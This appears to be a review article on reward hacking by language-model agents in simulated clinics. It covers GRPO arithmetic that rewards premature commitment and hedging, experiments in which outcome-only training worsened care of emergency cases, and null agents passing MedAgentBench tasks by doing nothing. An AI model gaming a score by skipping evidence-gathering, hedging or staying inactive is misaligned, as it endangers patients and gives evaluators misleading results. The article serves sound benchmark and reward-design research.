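# Reward hacking in simulated clinical workflows: how medical agents score well without clinical reasoning

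## How a simulated clinic scores an agent

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. In medicine it occurs in simulated clinics, where one program plays the patient, another may supply test results, and a scoring rule grades the medical agent playing the doctor. The agent is a language model that can take actions such as asking a question, ordering a scan or sending someone to hospital. Developers use these clinics to test and train agents because a missed heart attack harms no real patient and the same case can be run a thousand times. But an agent trained this way learns only from a single score, which it can sometimes raise without practicing good medicine.

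### One episode

An episode is one simulated case, from the first complaint to the agent's final decision, and its full record is called the trajectory. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 3.5 Flash model on about 57,000 generated cases, most of them telehealth consultations. In one case, a 33-year-old woman called Wendi types that her lips are really swollen and volunteers little else. The patient simulator, also a language model, has a much longer file on her. It lists mild hypertension, a penicillin allergy and one fact the simulator must not volunteer: two weeks ago she started lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure that can cause this kind of swelling. The simulator reveals this only if the agent asks for the name or class of the pill, not if it asks a general question about her medical history.

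In the trajectory that Liévin and colleagues print, the agent first checks that the patient's throat is not closing, then asks about onset, itching and hives, then whether she takes anything for blood pressure, and then what the pill is called. After sixteen turns it ends the conversation and files its decisions through software tools. It files emergency care as the urgency, lisinopril-induced angioedema (swelling of the deeper layers of the skin) as the diagnosis, and a plan that starts with stopping the drug. It then makes a last call to end the encounter. Together, the filings and this call are the agent's commitment, meaning the final action that ends an episode. Only then does a language model that has the true diagnosis start grading.

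If the agent had stopped at "a blood pressure pill", it could still have filed the same diagnosis, word for word, because that and the swollen lips already make an ACE inhibitor a reasonable guess.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) gives four language models separate roles: a patient who is given the symptoms, the doctor being tested, a measurement agent that holds the examination and test results, and a moderator that holds the correct answer. The doctor gets twenty interactions. Cutting this to ten lowered accuracy from 52% to 25%, probably because the doctor had gathered too little information about the patient. Accuracy was also slightly lower with thirty interactions than with twenty. The models in that comparison are now old, so only the drop from twenty to ten interactions is of interest. *Asclepius* (2026) simulates a whole emergency-department shift, in which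 several patients arrive on a schedule and test results come back after a delay. A patient can deteriorate past a hidden threshold while the agent is busy elsewhere, so asking one more question can be a mistake.

### Outcome, process and rubric

The simplest score is based on the outcome. AgentClinic's moderator compares the final diagnosis with the true one and marks it right or wrong. In training, an outcome-only reward may also subtract a small penalty for each question, but it doesn't depend on which evidence the agent gathered. A process reward gives credit for steps along the way, such as asking an informative question. A rubric is a checklist of criteria that can cover both the outcome and the process.

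The ResidencyRL reward is a rubric with penalties attached. Six dimensions each receive a mark between 0 and 1, and the main reward is

3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 intake + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style),

which gives at most 3 points. Penalties then take off up to 3. It is worth doing the sum for the agent that guesses Wendi's drug. Diagnosis and management together carry 1.67 points, and a lucky guess could secure most of them. Intake, the dimension that covers history-taking, carries 0.33. The guess looks like a bargain until the penalties come in: writing "started lisinopril two weeks ago" in the notes, when the patient never said so, ought to count as invented clinical information, which costs 2 points. So whether the shortcut pays depends on whether the checker catches it.

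Simulated clinics use three kinds of checker, which are fixed rules, checks of the action log, and LLM judges. Fixed rules handle whatever a program can count. ResidencyRL, for example, deducts half a point for a missing termination signal and penalises long conversations, with the penalty rising from 0.1 at thirty turns to 1.0 at forty. The action log records the agent's questions, orders and filings in sequence. It can show whether the agent ordered a test before making a decision, but not whether the result affected that decision. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses anything that requires reading and decides whether each criterion is met. Liévin and colleagues split their rubric over eight separate judge calls so that a warm bedside manner does not affect the marks for drug doses. Some other designs add a safety gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the agent fails any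 criterion treated as critical to patient safety.

The fullest recent argument for scoring an agent's process as well as its diagnosis is *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), a perspective published in PLOS Medicine in July 2026. Older medical benchmarks had a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. An agent's work doesn't fit that form, because the agent chooses what to find out, each choice affects the next, and several different routes through a case may be safe. Scoring only the endpoint therefore misses failures such as settling on a diagnosis too early, using tools to no purpose, and reaching a correct answer by a path no clinician would accept. The paper gives the example of a patient with abdominal pain in an emergency department, where the history guides the blood tests and the blood tests guide the imaging. Ruhrberg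 Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argue that a correct diagnosis after many misordered scans is not equivalent to an efficient workup that follows the guidelines.

They want benchmarks to assess whether each action was sensible at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps (such as treating without checking contraindications), and whether it wasted resources. Since cases rarely have one correct path, expert panels would have to define acceptable ranges of practice. They argue for this without a new experiment and admit that such benchmarks would be expensive. They also warn, in a single sentence, that agents could hack the new metrics. That warning deserves more weight, because each step that earns credit gives an agent another action it can take just to score.

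### From score to behaviour

Testing produces a score, and training also uses that score to update the model. Liévin and colleagues do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses the same method with a smaller Gemini model. In GRPO, the policy is the agent's learned way of choosing its next action, and a rollout is one sampled attempt at a case.

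1. Take one case and let the current policy attempt it several times. The model samples its words, so the rollouts differ.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's average from each score and, in the common version, divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

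Suppose a right diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't change. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this failure is easy to overlook, since loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the updates have no effect. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, so a case contributes to learning only when its rollouts earn different rewards.

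This can favour guessing when the clinic deducts points for questions. Suppose each question lowers the score by 0.01. Three rollouts ask ten questions, get the diagnosis right and score 0.90. The fourth asks two, guesses correctly and scores 0.98. All four diagnoses are correct, so the scores differ only because of the number of questions. After division by the standard deviation, the guess has an advantage of about +1.7 and each careful rollout has about −0.6, so a difference of 0.08 strongly pushes the agent towards asking less. Guesses are often wrong, and a wrong guess pushes the other way, so the habit takes hold only where guessing scores better on average. This is most likely with textbook presentations.

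An agent can also raise its score through a shortcut that it did not learn by training on that score. The models in AgentClinic were already trained and were only tested there. If one of them tends to answer early and the moderator marks the answer correct, its score overstates its skill, but the benchmark did not create the habit. Showing that training created it requires comparing the same model before and after training, or at least two closely related models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites such a pair from outside medicine. On a benchmark of tool use, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning. The survey treats this result as suggestive because it covers one model family under one protocol. A model whose weights no longer change can still adapt to a scorer during use if the feedback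 stays in its context, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes.

### What counts as reward hacking

Published definitions of reward hacking agree on the core idea. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as obtaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. The broader term "specification gaming" covers any case where an agent satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down once something optimises hard against it. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. If a score omits part of the job, training against that score gives the agent no reason to improve at that part, a point *EvalSafetyGap* also makes.

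An agent in a simulated clinic is reward hacking only if it gains score without doing the clinical work the score stands for. If an agent asks Wendi for the name of her pill, hears "lisinopril" and still diagnoses a food allergy, it has made an error but not hacked the reward, because it took the history and lost points. An agent that identifies the pill in four questions when another needs twelve is also not reward hacking, just more efficient.

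The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it was efficient or skipped work. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark that limits the number of questions, found that in non-emergency cases asking more questions was associated with better history-taking scores, though some models asked several and still scored poorly. An agent can also ask too much. Without the penalty for long conversations, Liévin and colleagues' agent fell back on reciting exhaustive lists of symptoms.

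The definition is harder to apply to a clinician who looks at a rash and diagnoses shingles within seconds. *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) uses shingles as an example of fast pattern recognition. A student seeing the rash for the first time doesn't recognize it, but with repetition the diagnosis becomes a reflex. The clinician's glance is the examination, though it looks terrible on an action log, which shows only one glance and one diagnosis. Shingles produces grouped blisters in a band on one side of the body, and *Varicella-zoster virus infection* (2026), a clinical review, calls the absence of lesions across the midline a key diagnostic feature. The review recommends laboratory confirmation when the diagnosis is uncertain or the patient is at high risk, for example because of pregnancy or a weakened immune system. In an ordinary case, the clinician already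 has the findings that support the decision. If the rash crosses the midline, Croskerry expects the clinician to switch to slower, analytical reasoning and look again.

An agent in a text simulation might read "painful rash on my chest" and commit to shingles without asking where the rash stops or what it looks like. On the simulator's cases, it may be right just as often as a clinician who diagnoses shingles at a glance. Both give the same answer in about as many actions, but the clinician has seen the rash, so the glance is not reward hacking. The agent's shortcut is reward hacking if the score is meant to represent diagnostic work and the agent gains by skipping it.

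Recognition at sight sometimes fails. Hori and Sakamoto (2026), in *Herpes zoster mimicking sciatica*, describe a 40-year-old man with shingles. A dermatology clinic mistook his rash for eczema, and his leg pain was attributed to a trapped nerve after he visited a chiropractor. These mistakes delayed the diagnosis, but there was no score to gain from them. The definition requires somebody to decide in advance which findings a given decision needs, and those findings vary by patient.

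### Premature closure, in people and in agents

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found cognitive factors in 74% of them. The most common cause was premature closure, the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure as it happened. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some with a distracting detail that pointed to the wrong disease. Mean accuracy was 0.27 without the distractor, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the start. Students who saw it at the start also read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, which fits the idea that they had already settled on a diagnosis. All the students had been told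 to hurry and that first impressions are often correct, so the effect may be larger here than on a ward. Al Essa and colleagues attribute closure to confidence in an early wrong idea, but they concede that students looking for confirmation of that idea might read at the same speed.

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) is more sceptical and calls premature closure a convenient label. To the student, the distractor is one more piece of clinical evidence, and a perfectly rational reasoner would also shift towards the wrong disease on seeing it. That explains the lost accuracy well enough, but it does not obviously explain the faster reading. Norman adds that reviewers have failed to agree on which biases are present in a given case. The way biases are coded adds to the ambiguity. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*,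 Abdulmohdi (2026) labelled 24 of 166 bias occurrences in a simulation as premature closure without recording whether the decisions were correct.

If the label is this loose for people, we can't use it to diagnose what goes on inside a language model. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, sensibly define it by behaviour, as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. They removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five leading models still picked one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. This shows how often the models commit when they should hold back, but the reason could vary from model to model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis from one that answers despite low confidence because its policy favours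 responding. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients with several conditions at once, likewise takes concepts from research on clinical error without assuming that they identify the mechanism in a model.

Agents trained in a simulated clinic can also stop early because doing so scored well in training, a cause with no close counterpart in the student experiment. For agents, the more neutral term is premature commitment, which means making a decision before obtaining the findings needed to support it, whatever the reason. The right fix still depends on the reason. Better-calibrated confidence should help a model that is too sure of its first idea, but it would do much less for an agent that stopped asking questions because its shorter rollouts kept scoring higher than the others in the group.

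## Committing to a decision before gathering the evidence

An agent that stops asking questions early avoids the penalty for further questions in every episode. It loses reward only when the missing evidence would have changed its decision. If those cases are rare enough, early commitment scores better under an outcome-only reward, and training that works as designed will teach it.

### When guessing outscores a work-up

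Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained agents on a reward of this form:

R = U[state][action] − c × questions

The state is the patient's true condition, which the agent cannot see, and the action is the final decision. The utility, U, is a number the designers assign to each pairing of state and action. Each question lowers the score by c = 0.03, so an agent that asks three questions and commits to an action with a utility of 0.90 scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

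Here is an invented example of how such a reward can go wrong. Suppose 3% of patients have an emergency that the opening complaint doesn't reveal. If the agent sends everyone to observation without asking anything, it earns 0.80 in an ordinary case and 0.20 in an emergency, for an average of 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.782. If it instead does a four-question work-up that always finds the right action, it earns 0.90 minus a 0.12 penalty for the questions, or 0.78.

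The agent that asks nothing wins by 0.002. Over a thousand patients it sends all thirty emergencies to observation and still has the higher average. With a margin this thin, a small change in any of the numbers reverses the result:

| Invented example | Observe at once | Four-question work-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| Question cost of 0.02 instead of 0.03 | 0.782 | 0.820 |
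| Emergency utility of −1 instead of 0.20 | 0.746 | 0.780 |
| Emergencies in 4% of cases instead of 3% | 0.776 | 0.780 |

So a designer could lower the penalty for asking questions or raise the penalty for missing an emergency. In theory either change is enough, but they don't work equally well in GRPO. Suppose half the rollouts in each group commit at once and half do the work-up. The shortcut leads by 0.02 in an ordinary case and trails by 0.58 in an emergency. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, with the signs swapped. Each emergency then pushes the policy towards the work-up as strongly as each ordinary case pushes it away, and there are 97 ordinary cases for every three emergencies.

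Lowering the emergency utility to −1 widens the gap in emergencies from 0.58 to 1.78, but the advantages stay at +1 and −1, and training still favors the shortcut. A smaller penalty for asking a question does help, because the work-up then scores higher in ordinary cases too, at 0.82 against 0.80. In real groups, rollouts that follow the same strategy also differ among themselves, and then a large gap does count for more than a small one. Still, a designer who relies only on a harsher penalty for missed emergencies may get much less from it than the averages suggest.

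In the invented example, the shortcut earns more reward than the other policy, so the problem is in the reward values. In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, the reward values favour gathering evidence, but the agents still learned to gather less of it.

### A clinic with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks: diagnosing acute chest or abdominal pain, reviewing repeat prescription requests, and dosing anticoagulants. In all three, the agent can only ask about one finding at a time or commit to a final action, which ends the episode. The diagnostic task has 18 findings, five possible final actions, and a limit of twelve turns. Every finding is either present or absent, and the simulator fixes the answers before the episode starts. The agent begins with little more than a complaint and an empty chart.

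This is much simpler than the consultation with Wendi, so it is possible to compute the best possible policy, called the oracle, exactly. Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, so they know how common each condition is and how likely each finding is. After any set of answers, the oracle can calculate the probability of each condition and the expected utility of each action. It then works out what it would do after each possible answer to every remaining question, and asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds the 0.03 deducted for asking. A question with a one-in-ten chance of changing the decision is worth asking only if the change would gain more than 0.30. The oracle sees no more of the patient than the agent does.

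In one chest-pain case, the oracle asks about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), signs of poor blood supply on the ECG, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure. All four are present, and it commits to emergency treatment. The reward is 0.83, which means the action itself is worth 0.95.

The agent was MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model with about four billion parameters. Murphy and Saenz trained it with GRPO on 300 generated cases per task, with eight rollouts per case. They then tested it twelve times on each of 60 held-out cases, which the same simulator generated separately. The table shows the average reward, which they call value, for the two tasks where the damage is clearest.

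| Policy | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics: untrained model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnostics: outcome-only GRPO | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Refill requests: untrained model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Refill requests: supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refill requests: supervised training, then outcome-only GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

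### Diagnostics: a better average and worse emergencies

In the diagnostic task, the oracle asks about 3.9 questions per case. Its average reward is 0.161 higher than that of the best fixed action taken without asking any questions, so gathering evidence clearly helps. The untrained model already asked too few questions, and outcome-only training moved it further from the oracle even as its overall score rose.

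Each question reduces the reward by 0.03, so asking 0.7 fewer questions adds about 0.02, more than half of the total gain of 0.034. The rest must come from better final actions, and there is some sign of these among the 35 moderate-risk patients. The share of these patients for whom at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward rose from 26% to 38%, though this varied a lot between training runs. The agent did learn something useful, since it got somewhat better at handling the patients who make up most of the average, but it got worse at handling those who could die.

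The evidence for the collapse on high-risk cases is thin, because only two of the 60 held-out cases are high-risk. Murphy and Saenz repeated the training with three random seeds, and the high-risk value averaged 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.037, against 0.160 for the untrained model. By the best-of-twelve measure, high-risk success fell from 0.50 to 0.33 ± 0.29. With two cases, each run can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average fell because one of the three runs failed the one emergency that the untrained model could handle. Murphy and Saenz call the collapse an illustration rather than a precise estimate, which seems right.

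The paper also includes one of these emergencies, a patient with abdominal pain. The oracle asks for four findings, gives emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In six of its twelve attempts, the agent trained on outcomes alone asked one question and admitted the patient, its most common behaviour on this case, and scored 0.17. Since each question lowers the score by 0.03, admitting an emergency must earn 0.20 and treating it 0.95. Three more questions would have lowered the score by 0.09 and could have gained 0.75. The shortcut therefore scores much lower on this patient even by the agent's own reward, but the agent can't tell this patient from others until it asks.

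### Hedging

Admitting the patient is a form of hedging, the overuse of a middling action that does tolerably well on common cases and avoids the high-stakes decision. An agent without evidence has to choose an action by its average utility over all the conditions the patient might have. Sending someone home is disastrous if they are seriously ill, and emergency treatment is a bad choice if they are well. Admission scores tolerably on average because it is rarely the best or the worst action. The observation policy in the invented example hedges in this way.

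Hedging and premature commitment often occur together, but they are different faults. An agent could ask ten questions and still admit every patient, or ask only one and choose drastic treatment. In Murphy and Saenz's anticoagulant task, the agent that asked too few questions tended to choose the aggressive option.

Admitting a patient is not necessarily a failure. On a real ward, a doctor who is uncertain about a patient can admit them to gain time, because the nurses keep watching and the blood tests come back in an hour. In the simulator, a commitment ends the episode, so admission gains no time and is scored as the final decision about the patient. Some of what looks like hedging there would be ordinary caution in a hospital. This doesn't excuse the agent in the abdominal case, which had eleven turns left and could have asked the remaining questions at a penalty of 0.03 each.

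Murphy and Saenz also designed the diagnostic task to elicit hedging. Emergency treatment needs several supporting findings, so an agent that asks one question rarely has grounds for it. A task in which a single test was enough to decide would leave much less room for this shortcut. Hedging also depends on the utilities, which Murphy and Saenz chose by hand, without validation by clinical experts. If admitting an emergency were worth −1 instead of 0.20, the average reward for hedging would be lower, but the arithmetic above shows that GRPO might not respond in proportion.

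### Refill requests: unlearning a careful habit

The diagnostic agent started from a model that already asked too few questions. Murphy and Saenz tested whether an agent that started out careful would stay careful. They used requests for repeat prescriptions, where the agent can approve the refill, change it, refuse it or pass it to someone else.

In one of these cases, a patient requests a lisinopril refill, and the chart contains no recent laboratory results. The oracle's three questions reveal that the patient's kidney function is declining, that the decline is mild, and that the patient is dehydrated. The oracle then adjusts the dose and scores 0.81. An agent that approves the refill without asking would miss these findings.

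Murphy and Saenz first used supervised training to teach the model to imitate worked examples of good question sequences. This raised the number of questions per case from 2.2 to 2.8 and the high-risk value from 0.151 to 0.195. They then continued with outcome-only GRPO. Questions fell to 1.3 per case and high-risk value fell to 0.032, well below the 0.151 measured before either stage. Overall value rose from 0.318 to 0.431, so the second stage would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the average.

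The careful model's overall value was lower than the untrained model's, which Murphy and Saenz attribute largely to over-investigation of harmless cases. Under their own reward formula, it seems this can't be the main reason. The 0.6 extra questions per case account for only 0.018 of the 0.068 shortfall, so most of it must come from how the episodes ended. Similarly, asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.113 recovery in overall value after GRPO. GRPO therefore shortened the conversation and also changed the model's decisions, in a way that helped the common cases and hurt the dangerous ones.

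This result is based on seven high-risk cases and a single training run. It agrees with the diagnostic result from a different starting point, and the high-risk value had already dropped to −0.007 at an early checkpoint. But both results come from the same small model and the same kind of simulator, so they don't show how often a larger model would behave the same way.

### Why training doesn't find its way back

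Training moves away from the oracle's policy even if that policy scores higher, partly because a single reward at the end applies to the whole episode. When an agent asks four questions and treats an emergency correctly, the update reinforces all four, including any that made no difference. The update also reinforces stopping after one question if the agent still scores well.

An agent that asks only one question probably also can't learn to gather more evidence through small policy changes. Dropping a question raises the score by 0.03 immediately, while adding one lowers it by 0.03 and helps only if the agent then asks the right follow-ups and relies on the answers enough to choose emergency treatment. An agent that asks a second question but still admits the patient scores 0.03 less, so the reward discourages the extra question.

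Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found a similar trap in other tasks. They argue that being bad at choosing what to ask keeps an agent from learning to update its beliefs on the answers, and vice versa. If it can't use an answer, it gains nothing by asking a good question, so training doesn't reinforce good questions. If it asks poor questions, it gets poor answers and has little to practise updating on. To test whether poor updating weakens the reward for good questions, they kept the agent's questions fixed and had a stronger reasoner interpret the answers. The reward then depended much more on how informative the questions were than it did when the agent interpreted the answers itself.

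One of their tasks is MediQ, where the agent questions a simulated patient and picks the best of several candidate answers to a medical question. Under outcome-only training, the reward rose but the number of new clinical facts per question did not. This supports Murphy and Saenz with evidence from a different model and mostly from a different training algorithm, PPO, although Zou and colleagues report that the problem can also arise with GRPO. The MediQ reward depended only on whether the answer was right. If agents don't learn to ask better questions even under that reward, then lowering the penalty for questions, as in the invented example, may not be enough.

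The most telling test replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This cut the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61% to 55.5% after training. The trained agent was more accurate without the patient's answers than the untrained agent was with them. It also stuck to its first judgement more often.

Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned to rely on the opening description and ignore the conversation. That is plausible, but the agent may instead have learned to get more out of the opening description, a real skill that would make it need the replies less. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the lack of improvement in questioning during training is better evidence of a shortcut than the smaller drop is. The 61% is well above the 50.5% that the paper's main results give for a Qwen model after ordinary outcome-only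 PPO, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups, and only the comparison within the test is safe to use.

### Early stopping without this reward

Outcome-only training isn't the only cause, since language models stop gathering evidence early even without it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on twenty difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request clinical data one item at a time before deciding on a diagnosis and treatment. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. In that last round, several models requested only one or two items and didn't see the molecular tests that the choice of treatment can depend on.

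Models that obtained more of the available information were also more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking more would have helped any particular model, because stronger models may be better at both asking and reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues suggest several causes for the late drop, including the length of the conversation by the third round and training on cases that give all the information at the start, but none involves a penalty for asking questions.

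The kinds of cases in which models commit early matter as much as how often they do it. In the open-ended part of their study, Handler and colleagues gave five models health questions that lacked necessary context. The models answered inappropriately 5% to 36% of the time when the question contained signs of urgency, and 73% to 96% of the time when nothing in it looked dangerous. They seem to react much more to visible danger than to missing information. This is a bad starting point for outcome-only training, because the reward for early commitment is misleading in emergencies that look ordinary at first.

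### When agents learn to ask more, or ask less for good reasons

Reinforcement learning can lengthen the conversation. Liévin and colleagues also used GRPO, and over the first 100 training steps their agent's median encounter grew from about 18 turns to 23. On held-out cases in which simulated patients hid or played down their symptoms, the trained agent missed warning signs in 31.5% of encounters, down from 45.5%, and skipped critical questions in 43.5%, down from 65.5%.

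The obvious difference is that their rubric rewards history-taking. Their agent could also talk for almost thirty turns before the length penalty began, whereas Murphy and Saenz penalized questions from the first one, and it started as a far more capable model. The comparison shows that GRPO can teach an agent to ask more, but not which of these differences was responsible. The figures also come from the same scoring pipeline that supplied the training reward, so they partly measure how well the agent learned to score well on that pipeline.

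A more direct remedy is to penalise early commitment. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a model that listens to medical conversations, such as those of ambulance crews, and decides at each point whether to name a diagnosis or wait. Their reward deducts a fixed penalty for any diagnosis named during the opening stage of the conversation, even a correct one, because a correct answer at that point may only reflect how common the diagnosis is. Under Murphy and Saenz's outcome-only reward, the same lucky answer would receive the full reward. The weakness of Ge and colleagues' rule is that it defines the opening stage by topic, such as introductions and the chief complaint, so the model has to wait even if a caller mentions the decisive finding in the first sentence.

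A fall in the number of questions is not always a shortcut. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to query real patients' records before recommending a first treatment. The number of queries fell during training while the overall reward rose, much as in Murphy and Saenz's experiments. But a third of this agent's reward is a score for information gathering, which goes down if the agent recommends a treatment too soon or investigates too much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to ask for more relevant information.

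They may well be right, but their clinic has no known best policy to compare the agent with. In Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task, we know that 1.8 questions are too few because the best policy asks about 3.9, but nobody can compute that number for a patient with colon cancer. The clinic's score for information gathering comes instead from a language model that compares the agent's work with what the patient's own oncologist documented.

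## Scoring by doing nothing or skipping steps

On some benchmarks, an agent can score points without opening the patient's record. Many patients need no new test or treatment, and a grader that checks only for unwanted orders can't distinguish an agent that read the record and correctly ordered nothing from one that never opened it.

### The null-agent test

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a simulated hospital record system and 300 tasks, half of them look-ups and half orders. *MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) added 300 tasks, most with more steps. The agent has no patient to question. It searches the record, applies a rule stated in the task, and places an order if the rule calls for one. In one of the newer tasks, the agent checks whether a urinary catheter has been in place for more than 48 hours without an order to remove it. If so, it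 must request the removal; otherwise, it should finish without ordering anything.

In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran a null agent on all 600 tasks. It ended every episode immediately without using a tool, yet passed 41.7% of the tasks. In four of the newer task types, between 70% and 97% of the patients needed no action. The grading was correct for those patients, so checking the tasks one at a time wouldn't have exposed the problem.

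The same weakness had already appeared outside medicine. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ignores the customer also leaves it unchanged. Rubric criteria that reward restraint can have the same flaw, because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing.

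A low-effort agent's score of 41.7% is a problem for evaluation, but a worse one for training. When Mantravadi and colleagues trained an agent with GRPO on the uncorrected tasks, in fewer than 200 steps it reached a policy that passed none of the tasks requiring action. The likely reason is that a small model rarely places a correct order, so when a patient needs one, all the rollouts tend to fail and the model learns little from them. When a patient needs nothing, rollouts that finish at once pass and any that place an unneeded order fail. Training therefore mostly reinforces doing nothing. The average score could still look respectable throughout, but a count of tool calls would reveal the collapse.

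### Repairing the benchmark

The repaired benchmark, MedAgentBench-v3, limits the number of no-action cases in each task type to the number of cases that require action. For the catheter task, this leaves nine of each. Mantravadi and colleagues also fixed several faults in the graders. Three task types had required answer formats that the instructions never mentioned, so a clinically correct answer could fail. Another grader used the current date to decide whether a follow-up CT scan was due, and by 2025 its answer was wrong for four of its 30 patients. The repaired version documents the formats and uses a fixed date in November 2023.

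The resulting set has 508 tasks, of which 463 require action and 45 don't. The null agent passes 8.9% of them. Tasks that involve only looking up a value count as requiring action, because an empty answer fails them too.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the original 41.7%. That figure implies 250 passes and 350 failures, but the null agent fails 463 tasks in the repaired benchmark, which is a selection from the same 600. Removing tasks can't create more failures. If 463 of the original tasks required action, the null agent should have passed at most 137, or 23%. For the 300 newer tasks alone, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 121 passes, or 40%, so the published figure may describe only those tasks. An unlisted grader fault could also explain the difference. Either way, inaction scored far too well on the newer tasks, but it may have scored lower across the whole benchmark than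 the published figure.

### A reward that discourages inaction

Rebalancing changes how often inaction is correct. Mantravadi and colleagues also shaped the reward, which means adding smaller rewards and penalties to the one for passing:

| Reward | When the agent receives it | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | It passes the task | Blocks none by itself, since inaction also passes when no action is needed |
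| +0.10 or +0.25 | It places an order of the right type and structure, even if details are wrong | Makes trying to order better than giving up |
| −0.15 | It places a needless order | Discourages ordering for everyone to collect partial credit |
| −0.20 | It finishes without using any tool | Discourages ending the episode at once |

If the −0.20 penalty applies every time the null agent finishes, including when it passes, its expected reward on the original mix of tasks is 0.417 × 1.0 − 0.20 = +0.217. After rebalancing, it is 0.089 × 1.0 − 0.20 = −0.111. So the penalty is too small to bring the expected reward for doing nothing below zero on the original tasks, at least if 41.7% is right. With the lower estimate of 23%, the expected reward would be close to zero, at +0.03.

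The −0.20 penalty is also easy to avoid. An agent that opens any record, ignores it and finishes has used a tool, so it isn't penalized. It would average 0.417 on the original mix and 0.089 on the rebalanced one, so rebalancing protects against this agent even though the penalty doesn't.

However, the repair leaves the benchmark with about ten action cases for every no-action case, because it limits only no-action cases and most task types had few of those to begin with. On tasks that may call for an order, a badly filled-in order scores at least 0.10 if the patient needs it and loses 0.15 if not. Ordering without checking therefore gains points on average once more than 60% of patients need the order. In the flu vaccine task, 28 of 30 do, so an agent that orders the vaccine for everyone, without checking when they last had it, could get nearly all of them right. A second baseline that always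 places the order would show how much of the score an agent can get this way.

These models tend to place needless orders. In one task, the agent must order a replacement dose if the patient's potassium is low, paired with a blood test the next morning. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues found that their GPT-4.1 agent ordered the blood test even when the potassium was normal, though they concede that a person might read the instruction the same way.

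### What the split scores show

With separate pass rates for the two kinds of case, a null agent scores 0% on one and 100% on the other. Mantravadi and colleagues tested six models this way, none of them current any more:

| Model | All tasks | Action required | No action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
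| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Null agent | 8.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

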